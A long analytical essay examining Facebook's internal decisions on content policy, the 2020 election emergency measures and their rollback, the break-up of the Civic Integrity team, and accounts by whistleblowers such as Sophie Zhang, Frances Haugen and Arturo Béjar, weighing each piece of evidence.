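"Correct the record" would have notified people who had interacted with a false story and sent them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for people who had shared misinformation about Covid-19, and employees wanted to extend it to other subjects. The newspaper's sources said policy executives vetoed the extension because the notices would go disproportionately to people who shared false news from right-wing sites. Rosen said the tool had not worked as well as hoped and the company had chosen other methods. The Covid-19 notices must have produced data that could show who was right, but Facebook has not published it.

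The other proposal was a classifier for "hate bait", posts that don't break any rules themselves but attract many hateful comments. Facebook used it only on groups. According to the sources, the policy team had determined that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Rosen said this could unfairly punish publishers for their followers' comments, and that an enemy could reduce a page's reach by filling its comments with abuse.

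Rosen's argument is much stronger here. A newspaper that reports on a synagogue attack may attract antisemites without having done anything wrong, and the sabotage he described would have been easy to carry out. His objection also explains the exception for groups, where administrators can usually keep strangers out. Policy staff may still have been thinking about right-wing publishers, but the proposal was seriously flawed either way.

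### The staff memo of December 2020

*Political Influences on Content Policy*, the internal post from December 2020, collected cases like these and linked to the discussions behind them. In early 2020, policy staff contested several decisions to classify publishers as repeat sharers of misinformation, which carried the penalties on Rosen's list. Most of their requests were on behalf of large conservative publishers, including Breitbart and PragerU. In one request, they described the publisher as "extremely sensitive" and warned that it had already complained publicly about bias.

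Kaplan had told the Washington Post that he consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers and that no whitelist exempted any of them from the misinformation rules. Both statements could be true, because staff could lift penalties case by case without keeping a list.

Some cases are ambiguous. In 2019 fact-checkers rated as false a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. Republican senators complained, and Facebook withdrew the rating under a draft policy it never formally released. An outside investigation then upheld the fact-check but found that the checkers should have disclosed their links to advocacy groups, so the senators' complaint had some merit on process.

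The clearest case is from July 2020, when Facebook decided against changes to group recommendations that would have reduced traffic to some political publishers. The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules* quotes the written explanation that the drop could lead to "accusations of shadow-banning and/or FB bias against certain political entities" during the election. There is nothing in the quoted part about whether the publishers deserved the traffic.

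The review also affected what staff proposed. In another post leaked with the memo, the departing data scientist suggested that colleagues found it hard to get approval for simply demoting more misinformation, so they designed projects nominally about giving users what they valued and chose which to launch by how much each reduced harm. The data scientist wrote that this was less efficient and harder to understand. A colleague who had worked on such projects called them something of a compromise between the possible and the ideal. If this is right, the list of rejected proposals understates the policy team's influence, because staff had already given up on the direct approach.

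### Self-protection or fair review

Facebook had good reason to look for unequal effects. A classifier trained by people who mostly share one political outlook might well make more mistakes about the other side, and a larger drop in that side's reach would be the first sign of it. The *Covington Interim Report* (2019), which Facebook commissioned from the law firm Covington & Burling, recorded conservatives' concern that the company's liberal culture was reducing the reach of their ideas. The lawyers collected complaints but did not analyse data to see whether the complaints were justified.

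When reviewers found that a change would affect one side more, they needed to ask whether it made more errors about that side or whether that side posted more of the harmful material. They apparently got an answer during the 2018 overhaul of News Feed. Kaplan asked whether the overhaul would hurt right-leaning publishers more, and the data showed that it would. The company had found that conservative outlets were pushing more content that violated its policies. Kaplan still won changes to make the effect more even, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Gruber (2020). If the Post's three anonymous sources are right, Kaplan was no longer checking for errors.

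Evidence from India suggests that Facebook was protecting itself from governments more than favouring conservatives. Before India's 2019 election, Wofford said, the company's systems against political spam and coordinated networks were flagging more activity on the side of the governing party, the BJP. A few days before voting began, Facebook froze enforcement against both problems worldwide. It resumed months later with a higher threshold, which one person told Wofford was meant to be "ultra defensible" in front of Congress or the press. In the United States, Republicans held the White House from 2017 to 2020, so fear of the government and favour to conservatives would have led to much the same decisions. "I think they do this as a scared company," Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor who had worked with Facebook, told the Post.

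Self-protection therefore explains the July 2020 decision and the more even News Feed better than fair review does. It explains less about hate bait. Sparing Sharing falls in between, because Kaplan raised a reasonable objection but Zuckerberg then weakened the change far more than anyone has shown the objection required.

Kaplan's sincerity also matters less because his team had to keep governments friendly while helping to decide which posts those governments' supporters would see. In June 2020, an engineering lead in Civic Integrity complained that Facebook was making the same people pursue two goals at once, and proposed separating content policy from public policy, as Twitter had. Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of Civic Integrity, also wanted them separated. One employee replied to the December memo that it was probably right on every point, but that following its advice might hasten the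 end of the company and all the good it did. Facebook declined to tell the Financial Times what had come of the proposals to separate the teams.

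## The Civic Integrity team and its break-up in December 2020

Samidh Chakrabarti proposed separating content policy from public policy. By his account, Guy Rosen, the vice president for integrity, told him that such talk "did not befit a leader at the company". Chakrabarti gave this account in feedback on Rosen that he sent to human resources in January 2021, some weeks after Facebook had broken up his team.

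The feedback became public through *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft that staff of the congressional January 6th Committee wrote from company documents and interviews. The committee left it unpublished, and the Washington Post obtained and posted it, according to Daily Maverick's *Social media firms bent rules to favour Trump*. The draft is the fullest account of the team's last months, but its editing is unfinished, a few of its dates are wrong, and some of its most striking passages give one man's side of a quarrel with his manager.

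### A team for elections

Civic Integrity developed in the years after the 2016 election, and much of its early work was abroad. In September 2018 Chakrabarti was director of elections and civic engagement, according to Facebook's *Q&A on Upcoming US and Brazil Elections* (2018), the transcript of a press call two weeks before Brazil began voting. That year Facebook opened an operations centre where engineers, researchers, lawyers and policy staff worked together during elections, and it went on to use the centre for elections in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Europe. The Information reported that Civic Integrity also dealt with politically fragile countries such as Myanmar. In July 2020, however, Chakrabarti listed among his team's "lowlights" that new policy requirements had blocked protections for at-risk countries.

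Members subscribed to an informal oath to "serve the people's interest first, not Facebook's", but it gave the team no extra power. Time magazine later called them "the Team That Put People Ahead of Profits", in a headline quoted by the campaign group Accountable Tech's *What's worse than an insurrection?*.

In the United States, Facebook had spent heavily since 2016 on catching foreign networks of fake accounts. Early in 2020, staff rated the risk from domestic networks "very high" because the company "was doing nothing to address it". They expected that even with executives' support they could lower the risk only to "high".

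After the August 2020 analysis of the most active civic groups, team members joined engineers and operations staff in Group Task Force. *Facebook Hosted Surge of Misinformation and Insurrection Threats*, an investigation by ProPublica and the Washington Post, reports that the task force removed nearly 400 groups before the election. People had seen posts in those groups nearly a billion times. One member told the reporters that Facebook should already have been doing this as part of normal operations.

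### Emergency measures for the 2020 election

The team also prepared 63 break-glass measures. In its review of the election, Facebook (2020) wrote that it had already used a similar "playbook of temporary measures" in the 2018 midterms and in other countries.

Managers decided when to switch each measure on. Most of the first set started in stages in October. The second set followed in the days after the vote, when false claims of fraud were spreading and an internal metric for violence and incitement had risen by as much as 45%. Facebook also designated the United States a "high risk location", which let it delete harmful posts more aggressively, according to NPR (2021).

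Once a measure was turned on, software applied it automatically. The measures included the limits on political groups and a "virality circuit breaker" that slowed posts linking to new or unknown websites. One employee thought the most useful measure against hate speech was demoting each post in proportion to the probability that it was hate speech. If a classifier put that probability at 10%, the post's score fell by 10%.

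This demotion reached far more hate speech than removal could. Facebook removed posts automatically only when its software was right 95% of the time, a threshold that caught about 1% of the hate speech on the site. To catch even 10%, the company would have had to accept that more than three-quarters of the flagged posts were innocent. Lowering posts slightly might be defensible at that error rate, though deleting them would not. The employee estimated that the demotion could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as Facebook was then acting on. But of 100 posts rated 10% likely to be hate speech, about 90 would be harmless if the classifier was accurate, and each would lose a tenth of its score. Zuckerberg had limited this demotion in April 2020 out of concern for MSI, and later allowed it at full strength only as an emergency measure.

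Facebook gave publishers secret scores for "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ), based on signals about their journalism, which normally had little effect on ranking. Zuckerberg also put off a plan to give these scores more weight in October because he worried about changing people's news sources just before a vote. After the election, Roose and colleagues reported, employees showed him that misleading stories about discarded ballots and skewed counts were among the most popular news on the site, and he agreed to the change. It took effect on 7 November. CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible.

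At a meeting the week after the election, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen told reporters that month, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." Nobody has produced such a plan, so he was probably right, but the employees were asking the company to make the changes permanent anyway. Some managers partly agreed. John Hegeman, the head of News Feed, wanted to keep the circuit breaker. Facebook did keep the ban on recommending civic groups and a milder demotion of probable hate speech.

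Facebook launched so many measures at once that it is uncertain how well they worked. A data scientist whose note appears in Mac and Frenkel's *Internal Alarm, Public Shrugs* (2021) guessed that they had cut violating content by at least half. The committee's draft attributes a 42% fall in views of misinformation to the demotion of people who repeatedly shared false stories. But that figure comes from an internal slide about groups, which also reported that misinformation's share of all views in groups had stayed flat. If both numbers are right, total views in groups fell too, and the demotion may have caused little of the fall in misinformation views.

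### The rollback

Facebook set 8 December as its target date for ending the measures and rolled back at least 34 of the 63. These are some of the main ones, with dates from the January 6th Committee draft:

| Measure | Launched | Ended | After the riot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud | 5 November | 30 November | Back for two new false claims, until 30 January |
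| Comment freeze in hateful or violent groups | October | 1 December | Back until 29 January |
| Demotion in proportion to probability | 20–29 October | 3 December | Back until late January |
| More weight for news-quality scores | 7 November | 10 December, in steps from 1 December | Back from 13 January to 16 February |
| Virality circuit breaker | 9 October | 10 December | No return listed |
| Limit of 100 group invitations a day | Mid-October | 16 December | Back for a time |
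| No recommendations of civic groups | 20 October | Never | Permanent |

The company had sensible reasons to stop the measures. By early December, its metrics for violent incitement had returned to pre-election levels. The data scientist who praised the measures also noted "collateral damage" to harmless posts and resentment among Republican users who felt singled out. Three former employees told Mac and Frenkel that the company began easing the measures in November, partly because it expected complaints.

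Other decisions are harder to defend. Staff mistakenly switched off three measures too early and left them off, because the error was "not likely to be obvious" and restoring them was not "worth the risk". One had stopped groups from renaming themselves with slogans that attacked the election. Employees tried to restore it on 6 January, but technical glitches hindered them.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, had asked Facebook to keep its protections in place through the Georgia runoff elections on 5 January. Executives discussed the request on 3 December and concluded that the protections were for national events that might overwhelm the company's usual processes, and that a state election did not qualify. Granting the request would have kept the protections in place until the day before the Capitol riot.

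Andy Stone, Facebook's spokesman, later said that "the measures we did need remained in place well into February". That was true of some measures. The higher weight for news quality ran into February, but with a gap of almost five weeks that included 6 January.

### The reorganisation

On 2 December Rosen announced that Facebook was dividing Civic Integrity's staff among other teams. According to memos The Information saw, the team's roughly 300 people would join Rosen's Central Integrity organisation. One part of the new structure would work on long-term responses to manipulation and other harms, another would build tools, and a third would watch for problems and limit them as they arose. Chakrabarti was on leave and likely to look for a new role when he returned. Several members of the team left the company around the same time, and Chakrabarti left in autumn 2021.

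Facebook said it wanted to spread the team's expertise. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, told ProPublica that the company had not given civic work a lower priority and could now apply methods "pioneered for elections" to subjects such as health. That explanation was plausible at the height of the pandemic, since software that finds fast-growing groups full of false claims about ballots can also find similar groups about vaccines. Managers had been planning the reorganisation for months, and Chakrabarti commented on proposals in the summer and autumn, so it was not a sudden punishment for the team's conduct during the election.

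Critics, including Haugen, thought the team had lost its independence and its ability to present a unified view. Some of the company's correspondence supports them. While the plan was taking shape, Rosen assured Hegeman that his team's "rocky relationship" with Civic Integrity was "very top of mind". In a performance review, Rosen told Chakrabarti that he needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams to meet expectations. Chakrabarti took this as a veiled attempt to stop him "bringing dissenting viewpoints to critical topics".

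A manager who mainly wants fewer quarrels doesn't need to find out whether a team is difficult because its leader is stubborn or because it keeps telling colleagues that their products do harm. Other integrity teams did not especially like Civic Integrity either, so the friction cannot all have been over growth or politics. But splitting up the team ended the friction without settling any of the underlying arguments.

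The public policy team's approval rights already limited the team's independence, so the break-up removed less of it than critics sometimes imply. The loss of a single advocate was more serious. Until December, one person was responsible for elections, led hundreds of specialists, and could put their case to Rosen or Zuckerberg. Afterwards, the same specialists worked for several managers who also handled spam, health misinformation and other problems.

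### Stop the Steal

Critics who say the break-up mattered point to the five weeks before the Capitol riot, when copies of the banned Stop the Steal group kept spreading the claim that Democrats had stolen the election.

Facebook had no rule against false claims that an election was illegitimate. Staff had removed the original group under what they called the "spirit of the policy" because it contained calls for violence. They mostly waited to act against the groups that replaced it until each had collected enough violations of other rules. By the end of November, they had found 321 such groups and acted against 43.

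Chakrabarti thought the "torrent" of these claims could be as serious for the company as Russian interference in 2016, and proposed a working group to study it. By his account, Rosen refused, saying that even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action". The quotation comes from Chakrabarti's complaint about Rosen, so it deserves some caution, but Brian Fishman, who ran the company's policy on dangerous organisations, told the committee that he recalled no follow-up to the proposal before the riot. If Chakrabarti quoted Rosen correctly, this is the clearest case in the record of a manager blocking research before it could produce an unwelcome finding.

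An internal task force did the study afterwards. Most employees could read its March 2021 report until BuzzFeed News revealed that it existed. Many then lost access. A Facebook spokesperson said its authors had posted it widely by accident and restricted it themselves. BuzzFeed News then published the text.

The task force called enforcement "piecemeal". Staff had judged each post and group separately, and most of the posts broke no rule on their own. Analysts did not see that the same people ran many of the groups, or that the groups had far more hate and incitement than the average civic group, until they looked at the groups together. Facebook had rules against fake accounts working together, but few against real people doing the same thing.

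The report also explains how the groups grew. Invitations accounted for 67% of joins, and 0.3% of the inviters sent 30% of the invitations. The largest group had 137 people who had each invited more than 500 others, and 88 of them administered other Stop the Steal groups. The limit of 100 invitations a day slowed them somewhat, but 137 people could still send 13,700 a day between them, and some used several accounts. There was also plenty of ordinary enthusiasm, as a third of members joined without an invitation and 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people.

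The task force admitted that it was writing with hindsight, and that in November it had been hard to tell a coordinated campaign from frightened people talking. Fishman told the committee that a ban on denying the election result would have silenced a huge part of the American right, including politicians and publishers, but he still thought Facebook should have done more. The groups shared many members with militias Facebook had already banned, and it could have treated the movement as it had treated QAnon.

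### One view in ten

In a note dated 9 November, the same data scientist wrote that content that "implied fraud" made up around 10% of civic content and 1–2% of everything Americans saw on Facebook. The note is the source of the best-known figure from this period, which is worded a little more strongly: 10% of American views of political material were of posts calling the vote fraudulent.

Those two numbers are consistent only if politics made up 10–20% of all views. *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (Schultz, 2020) put politics at about 6%. Americans surely saw more political content than usual while states were still counting votes, and the two analysts may have defined politics differently, so the discrepancy is a reason to treat the 10% as a rough estimate rather than to dismiss the note.

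The 10% shows how large the problem was, but the reorganisation on 2 December cannot have caused it, because the note covered Wednesday to Saturday of election week, 4 to 7 November. Civic Integrity was then at full strength, dozens of employees were watching the site, and most of the emergency measures were on or starting.

ProPublica reporters analysed more than 18 million posts in 27,000 public groups that a machine-learning model had identified as political. They found at least 650,000 posts attacking the election result between Election Day and 6 January, which is about 3.5% of the posts, or 10,000 a day. The count is probably low because the search left out comments and private groups. The reporters also found that Facebook removed groups much more slowly after the election and did not speed up again until the week of the riot. The Group Task Force had ended along with Civic Integrity.

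This is the strongest evidence that the break-up did damage, but the slowdown began after Election Day, so the break-up can explain at most the later part of it. Facebook had also removed all of the more than 300 QAnon groups in the data by October, so removals might have fallen anyway once the groups that were easiest to remove were gone. The reporters had to estimate each removal date from a group's last activity, and some administrators may have deleted their own groups. Facebook could have clarified this but did not answer questions about the data. Pusateri denied that the company had pulled back, and called it "absurd" to suggest that the riot would not have happened without Facebook.

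### The recommendations that continued

Facebook had promised, including once under oath to Congress, to stop recommending political groups. On 19 January 2021, the news site The Markup revealed that Facebook was still recommending them. The Markup paid a panel of Facebook users to share data from their feeds, and 12 of the 100 groups Facebook recommended to them most often were political.

Facebook began investigating the same day, and staff sent the matter up to Zuckerberg. They found two main causes. The company updated its list of political groups continuously, but servers and phones stored old recommendations for up to 48 hours. It also classed a group as political according to its last seven days of posts. A group that went a week without enough political content dropped off the list, and Facebook could recommend it again. About 12% of the list was turning over in this way, and that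 turnover produced almost 90% of the unwanted recommendations. (The committee's draft describes a rule under which a group, once classed as civic, stayed civic for life. Facebook may have changed the rule, or different teams may have used different ones.)

By 25 January an employee had declared the problem "mitigated", and for a while recommendations for political groups almost disappeared. But between February and June, nearly a third of the 2,315 panellists received at least one. A Facebook spokesperson said that only a small number of people had been affected in January and that the company was still improving its filters.

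This failure probably contributed little to the riot. Stop the Steal groups talked about politics constantly, so few would have dropped off the list, and they grew mainly through invitations. A reorganisation would not produce slow storage or a seven-day rule, which are engineering choices. The break-up might have made the error harder to notice, but nobody has shown that Civic Integrity had been checking for it.

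### What the break-up could have changed

The weaknesses that explain the most predate Civic Integrity's break-up. While the team existed, Facebook had no rule on attacks against an election's legitimacy, judged groups one at a time, and had never prepared properly for domestic networks. The failure to act on 278 of the 321 groups found in November also came before the break-up. Chakrabarti was still in charge when Rosen reportedly refused the working group.

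The rollback would very probably have gone ahead even if the team had stayed together, because Facebook ended its demotion of voter-fraud claims two days before the break-up and Rosen had called the changes temporary weeks earlier. The invitation limit is the most important case because the movement grew through invitations. Facebook lifted it on 16 December, three days before Trump called his supporters to Washington with a tweet promising a "wild" protest.

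A later internal assessment found that lower limits had cut accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and joins by 3% to 5%, with no significant effect on the harms the company tracked. But an average over all groups can easily miss a large effect on a few dangerous ones. The same assessment reported that the limit had stopped 400 people from sending more invitations to the original Stop the Steal group on 4 November, and another 250 the next day.

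Growth was therefore a reason for at least one decision. In Just Security's *Insiders’ View of the January 6th Committee’s Social Media Investigation*, however, committee investigators reported "little direct evidence" that concern for profits had held platforms back during the election. They thought fear of angering the political right was usually the stronger motive.

An intact Civic Integrity team could therefore have made the most difference after Trump's tweet of 19 December. Before the tweet, the signs were mixed, and on 7 December Facebook's own security staff thought the protests were "losing momentum". After it, a team responsible for elections, with a working Group Task Force, might have removed more groups or pressed to restore the invitation limit before the riot instead of after it. Fishman's team was still following the militias and prepared a crisis centre for 6 January, but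 he said the signals became "really concerning" only just after New Year. Chakrabarti's team had been worried since November, but it is doubtful that executives would have listened, given how they had answered him then.

The break-up also had longer-term effects. By 2022, about 60 people at Meta worked mainly on elections, compared with more than 300 on the 2020 election team, according to New York Times reporting quoted by the campaign group Accountable Tech. The group calls this an 80% cut, which may be too high because the 2020 figure included staff from across the company and others still worked on elections part-time in 2022. Zuckerberg had also stopped his weekly meetings with election staff, who met Nick Clegg instead. In August 2022, Chakrabarti, by then outside the company, complained that Meta's plans for the midterms did not mention any temporary changes to ranking. He thought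 those mattered much more than any particular rule about what people could post.

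## Accounts by departing employees and whistleblowers

Chakrabarti was one of several integrity staff who criticised Facebook after leaving. Witnesses like him can explain what documents usually leave out, such as why nobody answered a proposal or what a manager said in a private meeting. But memory is fallible, and people who have fallen out with an employer tend to tell the story in their own favour. The most useful accounts therefore contain claims that others can check, and Sophie Zhang's contains an unusual number of them.

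### Sophie Zhang and the fake accounts

Zhang joined Facebook in January 2018 as a data scientist on the team that dealt with fake engagement, meaning likes, comments and follows from accounts that misrepresent who is behind them. Most of this activity was ordinary spam. Looking for political cases was not part of her job, and she told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that she had been "essentially moonlighting" (*Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021). She searched worldwide instead of waiting for complaints. By the time Facebook fired her in September 2020, she had found political manipulation in about 25 countries.

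On her last day she posted a long memo to the company's internal message board. BuzzFeed News obtained it and reported its main cases, some of which Zhang later described in more detail to Parliament:

| Place | What Zhang reported | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Honduras | Thousands of fake assets praising President Juan Orlando Hernández, hundreds of them run openly by an administrator of his page | Facebook began investigating after nine months and removed the network after eleven and a half; it was back within two weeks |
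| Azerbaijan | Thousands of fake assets that the ruling party used to harass the opposition | Facebook began investigating about a year later |
| United States, 2019 | Russian fake activity around a prominent political figure, reported by a NATO researcher who was about to brief Congress | Zhang quickly investigated and removed it |
| Delhi, 2020 | More than a thousand actors trying to influence a local election | Zhang helped take the network down, and Facebook did not announce it |
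| Bolivia and Ecuador | Fake activity for an opposition candidate and a government, respectively | Zhang gave both cases low priority because of her workload |

Facebook's own notices confirm much of this. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras*, Gleicher (2019) announced the Honduran removal for the company and linked part of the network to people who managed social media for the government. He counted 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages, slightly fewer than Zhang's "thousands". In October 2020, a month after her memo leaked, Facebook removed nearly 8,700 accounts and Pages that it linked to the youth union of Azerbaijan's ruling party. Zhang had written that the people behind the network worked from nine to six on weekdays. In a statement quoted by Public Radio of Armenia, Facebook also said they appeared to post in regular weekday shifts.

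The notices do not give the date when the company first learned of either network, so the evidence for the delays is mainly Zhang's own account. But Ortutay (2021) reported in *Facebook whistleblower*, an interview for the Associated Press, that Facebook had not disputed the facts of Zhang's story. Zhang also gave a reporter at the Guardian a trove of documents, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A tale of two Facebook leaks*.

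The delay occurred partly because Facebook had a team for fake accounts but none for fake Pages, the profiles it provides for businesses and public figures. Most of the Honduran network consisted of Pages that the operators had disguised as people with false names and stock photographs. Zhang told Ortutay that everyone she approached agreed the activity was bad, but nobody could agree on whose job it was. She raised it with her manager, her manager's manager, the threat intelligence team and many integrity teams, and also briefed Rosen.

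Zhang thought the rest of the explanation was that nobody outside the company was complaining about Honduras. Outsiders whom Facebook ignores can go to the New York Times, but employees are not supposed to. The NATO researcher's case fits this well, since Zhang dealt with it almost at once. One leader told her that her civic work was not "impactful", reasoning that if the problems mattered, the press would already have noticed them. That reasoning implies that an internal team could never find an important problem before journalists did.

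Gleicher's notice gives limited support to Zhang's claim that most removals started with outside tips. It covers four networks, and for three of them he credited help from civil society groups, public reporting or local law enforcement. The exception was the Honduras network, which Zhang had found. Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

Facebook spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois responded to the memo by saying that the company had specialised teams working full-time on coordinated manipulation, had removed more than 100 networks, and carefully investigated each issue, including those Zhang raised. By May 2021 the total was more than 150, and about half were domestic networks in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. These removals show that Facebook did not ignore those regions altogether, but they do not explain why it took almost a year to act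 in Honduras. Zhang compared the company's response to that of a spouse who, asked whether they did the dishes yesterday, replies that they always prioritise clean dishes.

However, Facebook may have delayed acting on the Honduras network because its full-time investigators were busy with worse cases. Zhang was not on their team and may not have known everything they were working on. Settling the question would require a list of all the networks staff reported, with the date each was reported and removed and some measure of how serious it was. Facebook has not published such a list.

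Zhang was careful about the limits of what she knew, which makes her more believable. When the committee's chairman suggested that Facebook might have tolerated the fake accounts because they increased engagement, she said there were far too few of them to matter and doubted that anyone had considered this. She also told the committee that in her experience real people spread most misinformation. In 2019 colleagues had urgently asked her about six times to investigate supposed bots praising Boris Johnson, but the accounts turned out to be British people pretending to be bots as a joke.

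She thought politics caused some of the delay. She said fake accounts were often easier to remove when they had no direct tie to a politician, which made leaders who used them openly safer than unknown people who did the same. She blamed the arrangement that Chakrabarti had wanted to end, in which the same people made content rules and maintained good relations with politicians.

Her dismissal is harder to interpret. Around the start of 2020, managers told her to stop the civic work and concentrate on her assigned job or lose it. Nobody had formally told her no before then, and she guessed that people did not want a refusal on record. She told Ortutay that she had been underperforming. An employer can reasonably expect a data scientist to do the job it hired her for, but her organisation judged problems by their volume, and she estimated that 99% of the activity it concentrated on was essentially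 spam. A year spent on one president's fake supporters would look unproductive by that standard.

### Farewell notes and the staff survey

Staff who left Facebook commonly posted a farewell note on the internal message board, though few were as long as Zhang's. The data scientist who proposed weighing engagement against the prevalence of harm was also leaving, in December 2020. In some ways a note like this is better evidence than an interview given years later, because the writer's memory is fresh, the readers are colleagues who know the subject and can reply, and the writer no longer needs a good performance review. But it is also a last chance to settle scores, and staff who leave happy have less reason to write about what went wrong.

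A company survey in late 2020 is less vulnerable to this problem because it covered current employees. About half thought Facebook was good for the world, down from roughly three-quarters earlier in the year. Departures by the most disillusioned employees cannot explain the fall, because they should have raised the share of optimists among those who remained. Zhang pointed out another bias in the company's favour, that people who think Facebook is evil seldom apply to work there.

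The survey is still weak evidence about harm. An engineer who builds payment software knows little more about hate speech in Ethiopia than a newspaper reader does, and Facebook's terrible press in 2020 may have influenced employees' answers. The survey does show that doubts about the company had spread far beyond a few integrity specialists.

### Frances Haugen

When Facebook recruited Haugen, she asked for a job related to misinformation, and she worked on that subject in Civic Integrity from June 2019. In October 2021 she said on television that dissolving the team after the election felt like "a betrayal of democracy", and she believed the decision had contributed to the attack on the Capitol. Her larger complaint was that she had repeatedly seen Facebook put its own interests ahead of the public's when the two conflicted. She copied the documents as evidence of this, and her lawyers used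 them in at least eight complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

On 5 October 2021, Frances Haugen told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook's leaders knew how to make Facebook and Instagram safer but would not because they put profits first. The documents support the claim that leaders knew how better for Facebook than for Instagram. On Facebook, staff had tested ranking changes that made harmful posts less visible, and executives had limited or refused some of them. On Instagram, hidden like counts and the well-being teams' changes of early 2021 had done little in tests. The company could have tried harder there, but its researchers do not seem to have had a remedy that had worked in tests and was awaiting approval.

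Insiders disagreed about the second half of Haugen's claim, which concerns motive. In her memo, Zhang denied that the failures came from bad intent. She blamed a lack of resources and an obsession with public relations, and described many of the company's actions as "slapdash and haphazard accidents". The Capitol riot investigators thought fear of the political right had usually mattered more than profit during the election. Haugen's explanation fits some ranking decisions, particularly Zuckerberg's refusal to accept a material loss of MSI, but it is too simple to explain the whole record.

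Facebook responded that Haugen had not worked on some of the subjects she described. Zuckerberg wrote that many of the claims made no sense and that most employees would not recognise the "false picture of the company". He also argued that Congress was the right body to weigh one social good against another.

The objection about Haugen's experience is fair on Instagram, where she was repeating other people's research. Her testimony there adds little to the studies themselves, and she was less likely to notice a mistake. The letter that accompanied her disclosures wrongly applied a figure about girls who already had suicidal thoughts to all teenage girls, an error that a researcher from Instagram would probably have caught. But the objection does not apply to civic misinformation, which she worked on, and it cannot discredit a document that somebody else wrote.

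Frances Haugen's account is better evidence of how the break-up of Civic Integrity affected the people on the team than of how it affected the January 6 riot, because no one on the team could have observed what would have happened if Facebook had kept it together.

### Arturo Béjar

Béjar, a more senior witness, worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, rising to engineering director and dealing largely with cyberbullying. He came back as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, partly because of how people had treated his teenage daughter on the app.

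In 2021 Béjar warned executives about the team's survey findings. One of his emails, to Chris Cox, then chief product officer, described a large gap between the prevalence of rule-breaking content that the company reported and the harm that users reported, according to Gulf Times' *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial over social media's harm* (2026), a Reuters story. Both figures could be accurate, since the first counted views and the second counted people, but Béjar was right that parents could not tell from prevalence how likely a child was to have a bad experience.

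Five years later he read that email to jurors in Oakland, California, as the first witness in a case that a group of states had brought against Meta. The email is stronger evidence than his memory because it proves he made the argument at the time, to someone with the power to act.

Béjar also testified that it was "practically impossible" to deliver features that addressed well-being and safety, and he blamed the company culture that Zuckerberg had created. Zuckerberg had written in 2021 that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety. Béjar told the court that, based on his experience at the company, this was inaccurate, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

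"Practically impossible" is too strong if taken literally, because Instagram did ship safety features while Béjar was there, including a control for sensitive content. Béjar answered that many of Meta's safety features were "designed to fail" because users had to switch them on. He compared this to a car whose driver has to turn on the airbag before every trip. Hidden like counts support his point, because Instagram tested the feature as a default but released it as an optional setting. This doesn't show that anyone intended such features to fail, since a company might also make a setting optional if many users disliked the change.

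Meta denied the states' allegations. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt argued in his opening statement that the company had been sensitive to the risks to teenagers, had tried to address them and had not deceived the public. Under cross-examination by another Meta lawyer, Brian Stekloff, Béjar said that his colleagues were qualified people whom he respected, and that none of the safety problems he worked on had been solved. This testimony helped Meta a little, because it suggested that the problems were hard even for capable people who wanted to fix them, but it did not rebut his complaint that the company had rejected or weakened the fixes those people proposed.

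Meta also argued that his opinions went beyond the scope of his work there. That objection is somewhat reasonable for his claims about the whole company's culture, but less so for his account of Instagram's surveys, which he helped run. Before the trial, Meta had tried to stop him from testifying, saying he had failed to preserve evidence by deleting Signal messages with other former employees. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the attempt. If he did delete them, the loss matters because the messages might have shown whether the former employees had influenced one another's accounts.

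### Who speaks and who stays silent

Former employees who thought the company had behaved reasonably are much harder to find in the public record. Lindsey Shepard, who defended the review process for integrity changes, is one of the few to say so by name. Some former integrity workers later founded the Integrity Institute, a professional association for the field, which suggests they thought the work was worth doing even if they were unhappy with Facebook.

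The critics were often less hostile than the headlines about them. Zhang told Ortutay that Facebook had historically been very open, and that as a junior employee she had been able to join discussions with a vice president. In her memo she urged colleagues to stay and fix the company. She also told Parliament that when her findings about Azerbaijan came out, the opposition leader Ali Karimli thanked Facebook for giving his side a voice, then suggested that the company hire someone who spoke Azeri.

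Facebook's severance terms gave unhappy employees a reason to stay quiet after they left, so public accounts may understate how many had complaints. The company offered Zhang $64,000 on condition that she sign a non-disparagement agreement, and she refused so that she could speak. After she posted her memo, Facebook removed it from the internal board and contacted her web host and domain registrar to get a password-protected copy taken offline. An employee with the same complaints who needed the money might well have signed, and nobody outside Facebook knows how many did.

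## Deactivation and feed experiments run with outside partners

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a few weeks and compare them with users who stay. The comparison helps estimate how people would have fared without the product. An employee could not learn this just from knowing that teenagers blamed Instagram for their unhappiness or that angry posts spread fastest.

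### Four weeks off Facebook in 2018

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) reports a deactivation experiment run around the 2018 US midterm elections. The economists recruited 2,743 users through Facebook advertisements that did not reveal the subject. They asked each person how much money they would want to deactivate their account for four weeks, and kept the 61% who named a price below $102. They then paid a random part of this group to deactivate and let the rest use Facebook as usual. Checks of public profile pages showed that over 90% of the people they paid kept their accounts deactivated.

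The economists reported the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another:

- well-being rose by 0.09
- political polarisation fell by 0.16
- knowledge of the news fell by 0.19

A person with median well-being who improved by 0.09 standard deviations would overtake fewer than 4% of the others. That is a small effect, but the economists put it at 25% to 40% of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. People who left Facebook gained an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family, but also more time watching television alone.

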